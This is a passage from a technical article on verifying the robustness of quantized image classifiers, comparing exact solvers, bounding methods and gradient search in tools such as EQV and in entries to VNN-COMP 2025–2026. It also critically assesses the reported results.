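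A solver's counterexample can lie anywhere within the radius, so its distance from the original image is a poor measure of how large a change the attack needs. The tester can find the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists by running the solver repeatedly and halving the range of possible radii each time. For whole-number radii from 1 to 16, this takes four runs. A gradient search can give only an upper limit on the smallest radius. If it succeeds at a radius of 12 and fails at 11, the smallest radius may still be 11 or less.

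### Cost

A gradient search with a fixed number of steps takes the same time at any radius, but a solver's time depends heavily on the radius, the size of the network and the number of bits. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments, the solver's time per image grew from 18 minutes at 6 bits to nearly 9 hours at 10 bits. They also proved a 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons robust on 99% of the images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but at 7 bits and above every run on that network timed out.

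Henzinger and colleagues made the bit-vector method much faster. They first calculate a range for every neuron, then use it to remove cases that can't occur and to give each variable only as many bits as it needs. They also reuse multiplications that several neurons share. On a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Some of this came from a newer SAT solver, which on its own reduced the median to 2,798 seconds. The medians include only the images that each version solved, so the share of solved images is a better guide:

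| Radius | Original method | With newer SAT solver | With all improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Removing the impossible cases mattered most. Without that step, the method solved 22.5% of the images across all four radii instead of 81.3%.

Integer programming has similar limits. With a radius of 4 and 300 seconds per image, Huang and colleagues' integer program on its own solved all 100 test images for an 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 units, but only 3 for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units.

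Jia and Rinard's solver is the exception. It takes between 0.01 and 0.2 seconds per image, including the time to write out the formula. It is this fast because they trained the networks to be easy to verify, with most weights set to zero and a penalty on high counting thresholds. The larger digit classifier was 96.26% accurate after this training. Without the penalty it was 98.88% accurate, but the solver failed to finish within an hour on 65% of the images.

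## Running the search before an exact solver

EQV, the verification tool that Huang and colleagues built, tries two faster methods before it calls an exact solver. One can prove a network is robust at an image, and the other can prove it is not. The solver handles the images that neither method settles.

### The three stages

1. **Bounds.** For all inputs within the radius, EQV calculates a range that is certain to contain each value in the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the network is robust at that image.
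2. **Search.** EQV runs its seven-step PGD on the float copy. If this finds a counterexample, the network is unsafe at that image.
3. **Solver.** The integer-programming solver Gurobi works on the remaining images, with the ranges from the first stage to help it.

Suppose the example neuron's first input code lies between 58 and 62 and its second between 38 and 42. The value before rounding, 0.2·q₁ − 0.125·q₂ + 21.75, then lies between 28.1 and 29.4, so the output code is 28 or 29. ReLU acts only below 20 and clipping only above 255, so neither can change this output. With these ranges, the integer program doesn't need the 0–1 variables that indicate whether ReLU or clipping acts.

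To calculate the ranges, EQV uses Marabou, an existing verification tool for ordinary ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues had to teach it two new operations. For rounding, they use the fact that the rounded value lies within half a code of the original. For clipping to the range from lb to ub, they use two ReLU-type steps:

Clip(x) = ub − ReLU(ub − max(x, lb))

The ranges are usually wider than the true ones. If two neurons always output the same code, either 28 or 29, their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Marabou tracks some relations between neurons to limit this, but each rounding step loosens them. According to Debbas and colleagues, handling rounding and clipping as two separate steps, as EQV does, widens the ranges further. Their method avoids this by using a single band, and they prove that no narrower straight band is possible. They have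 not yet used it to prove robustness.

### What each stage contributes

Huang and colleagues tested EQV on seven classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, which they had quantized with PyTorch's default static method. Five have one to three hidden layers of 100 to 512 units, and two have a single convolutional layer. For each network and radius, they used 100 test images with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number of timeouts for the solver alone, the solver with bounds, and the full tool, in that order. "2 × 256" means two hidden layers of 256 units.

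| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 2 | 31 / 36 / 17 | 57 / 60 / 15 |
| 2 × 100 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 77 / 38 / 32 | 98 / 81 / 73 | 98 / 94 / 73 |
| 3 × 100 | 95 / 8 / 5 | 100 / 78 / 72 | 99 / 96 / 78 | 99 / 99 / 54 |
| 2 × 256 | 67 / 11 / 10 | 99 / 62 / 55 | 99 / 99 / 77 | 99 / 99 / 50 |
| 2 × 512 | 97 / 16 / 15 | 100 / 89 / 87 | 100 / 99 / 92 | 100 / 100 / 78 |
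| Convolutional, 2 channels | 93 / 2 / 1 | 90 / 9 / 3 | 90 / 38 / 24 | 93 / 55 / 21 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 94 / 0 / 0 | 84 / 5 / 4 | 70 / 11 / 11 | 46 / 11 / 10 |
| Total of 700 | 453 / 40 / 34 | 557 / 288 / 255 | 587 / 460 / 372 | 592 / 518 / 301 |

The difference between the second and third numbers is how many timeouts the search removed. It removed 6 at a radius of 4, then 33, 88 and 217 at the larger radii. The bounds removed fewer timeouts as the radius grew, from 413 at a radius of 4 to 74 at 16.

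The search adds little time. On the one-layer network at a radius of 4, where there was almost nothing to find, it raised the total for 100 images from 93.5 to 104.1 seconds, or about a tenth of a second per image. At a radius of 16, it cut the total for the same network from 21,172 to 6,622 seconds. The paper's entry for the 2 × 256 network at a radius of 16 must contain an error, because it gives a total of 12,021 seconds, while 50 timeouts of 300 seconds would alone take 15,000.

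Huang and colleagues say that EQV is up to 100 times faster than the solver alone. The clearest case is the four-channel convolutional network at a radius of 4, where the total time fell from 28,235 to 205 seconds. Nearly all of that gain came from the bounds, which had already reduced the time to 222 seconds.

### Why the radius matters

At a radius of 4, EQV found counterexamples for only 1 to 8 of the 100 images, depending on the network, so the search could not save much time. At a radius of 16, it found them for 22 to 87 images. A larger region contains more counterexamples, so each search is more likely to succeed. This also helps the solver, which can stop at the first counterexample it finds. That probably explains why the solver alone had fewer timeouts on the four-channel network as the radius grew.

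Bounds become less useful as the radius grows. If the input codes of the example neuron can move by 4 instead of 2, the range before rounding doubles in width, from 1.3 to 2.6 codes. In a network with 784 inputs and several layers, these ranges soon grow so wide that the scores of different classes overlap. Calculating them can then waste time. On the one-layer network, the solver timed out slightly more often with bounds than without them at radii of 12 and 16.

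The hardest images are those whose largest safe radius is close to the test radius. If the test radius is slightly smaller, the network is robust, but the correct class wins by so little that the overestimated ranges overlap. If it is slightly larger, counterexamples exist, but they occupy a small part of the region and the search can easily miss them. Either way, the solver has to work through a huge number of cases. Alsmann and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this in general. With EQV, every network timed out most often at a radius of 12, although the 2 × 100 network timed out just as often at 16.

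Designers of verification benchmarks use the same idea to select difficult images. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, includes a benchmark of transformer image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers removed an image if PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or if a simple bounding method proved robustness.

### Verdicts after 30 minutes

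Huang and colleagues also ran EQV with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The next table gives the percentage of images that it proved robust, proved unsafe and left undecided, in that order.

| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| 2 × 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
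| 3 × 100 | 93 / 3 / 4 | 45 / 6 / 49 | 12 / 18 / 70 | 0 / 46 / 54 |
| 2 × 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| 2 × 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 89 / 7 / 0 | 75 / 20 / 1 | 43 / 46 / 7 | 10 / 78 / 8 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

For three networks, the figures add up to only 96% or 98%. The missing share is the same at every radius, so it may consist of images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

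Allowing six times as much time helped mainly with the smaller networks. Across all four radii, the number of undecided cases fell from 289 to 126 on the 1 × 100, 2 × 100 and convolutional networks, but only from 673 to 620 on the other three. Running the solver and the bounds on 20 parallel threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

The paper does not report how many counterexamples the search missed but the solver found. Its tables allow a partial estimate if the 300-second and 30-minute time limits applied to the same images. On the 2 × 512 network at a radius of 16, the solver with bounds settled no image within 300 seconds, while the full tool settled 22. All 22 were unsafe, so the search must have found their counterexamples. The other 78 images were still undecided after 30 minutes and may also have counterexamples.

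The search looks less effective on the 2 × 100 network. At a radius of 16, EQV settled 27 images within 300 seconds, so the search can have found at most 27 counterexamples. After 30 minutes, EQV had found 59 counterexamples. The search takes a fixed number of steps and does not benefit from a longer limit, so the solver must have found at least 32 that the search had missed. That is more than half of the total, but it is a single result from a paper with at least one error in its tables. The seven-step search takes so little time that a tester could restart it many times before calling the solver.

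### Two comparisons to treat with caution

Huang and colleagues compared EQV with QVIP, an earlier tool that also calculates bounds and then runs an integer-programming solver, but has no gradient search. On the one-layer network at a radius of 4, QVIP timed out on 30 of the 100 images and EQV on none. At a radius of 8, QVIP timed out on all 100 and EQV on 2. However, the tools verified different networks, which had the same layer sizes but not the same weights or arithmetic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *QVIP* that their tool assumes a simpler kind of quantization in which every scale is a power of two, so it cannot represent PyTorch's scheme. Huang and colleagues present the comparison as a rough reference. Even without bounds or search, their solver timed out far less often than QVIP at these two radii, which they attribute to a more compact set of inequalities.

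Their second comparison sets each quantized network against its original float model. On the two-channel convolutional network at a radius of 16, ten images changed from unsafe to safe after quantization. EQV proved only ten images robust there, so all ten would have been unsafe on the float model. On the four-channel network at a radius of 4, all eight unsafe images had supposedly been safe before quantization, while seven others had changed from unsafe to safe. Comparing unrelated images would produce changes on about this scale. The changes also conflict with evidence that attacks transfer well between float models and their 8-bit versions. A mistake in matching the images is a more likely explanation than a real effect of quantization.

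Huang and colleagues also conclude that, above a certain radius, the quantized networks resist attacks better than the original float models. But they count undecided images as resisting, and the quantized networks had more undecided images.

### Combined tools in 2025 and 2026

Several entries in VNN-COMP 2026 search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Vanderbilt University's NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, then calculates increasingly precise ranges. It worked the same way in the previous year's competition (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NNV's successor, n2v, includes PGD. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD, then two bounding methods, and stops without an answer if neither settles the question.

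SuperSimple is useful for judging the search because it has no exact solver. The table compares its numbers of counterexamples and proofs with those of α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, on several benchmarks and on the regular track, the main part of the competition. α,β-CROWN combines bounds with a systematic split of the problem into cases.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
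|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Networks trained to be provably robust | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Power grid control | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 |
| Regular track | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |

On the first three benchmarks, a simple search found as many counterexamples as the best tool in the competition, but simple bounds produced far fewer proofs. A failed search does not mean that no counterexamples exist, as the power grid benchmark shows. Its designers had adjusted the allowed changes until a simple PGD attack found nothing, yet α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples and SobolBox, which uses no gradients from the network, found three.

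Nearly all of these networks use floating-point arithmetic and have true gradients, so the results do not measure how well a surrogate gradient works. The exception is a benchmark of three one-bit networks that recognize traffic signs. It has 45 tasks, covering three images per network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, and allows up to 480 seconds per task. The benchmark was in the competition's extended track in 2025 and moved in 2026 to the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. The descriptions of SuperSimple and n2v do not mention a surrogate gradient for the sign function in the one-bit networks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses 8-bit networks.

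Outside the competition, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also calculate bounds first and pass the unsettled cases to an integer-programming solver, but they describe no gradient search. Their paper, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, addresses the different question of whether an attacker could change a network's answers by flipping bits in its stored weights. Their networks quantize only the weights and have between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons.

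The traffic-sign networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most or all of them one-bit. EQV's largest 8-bit network has about 670,000 weights and 1,024 hidden units, and EQV settled 89% of its images at a radius of 4 but only 22% at 16. The largest floating-point network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks change only one pixel. In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues still described exact methods for quantized networks, including EQV's, as computationally expensive and hard to scale.
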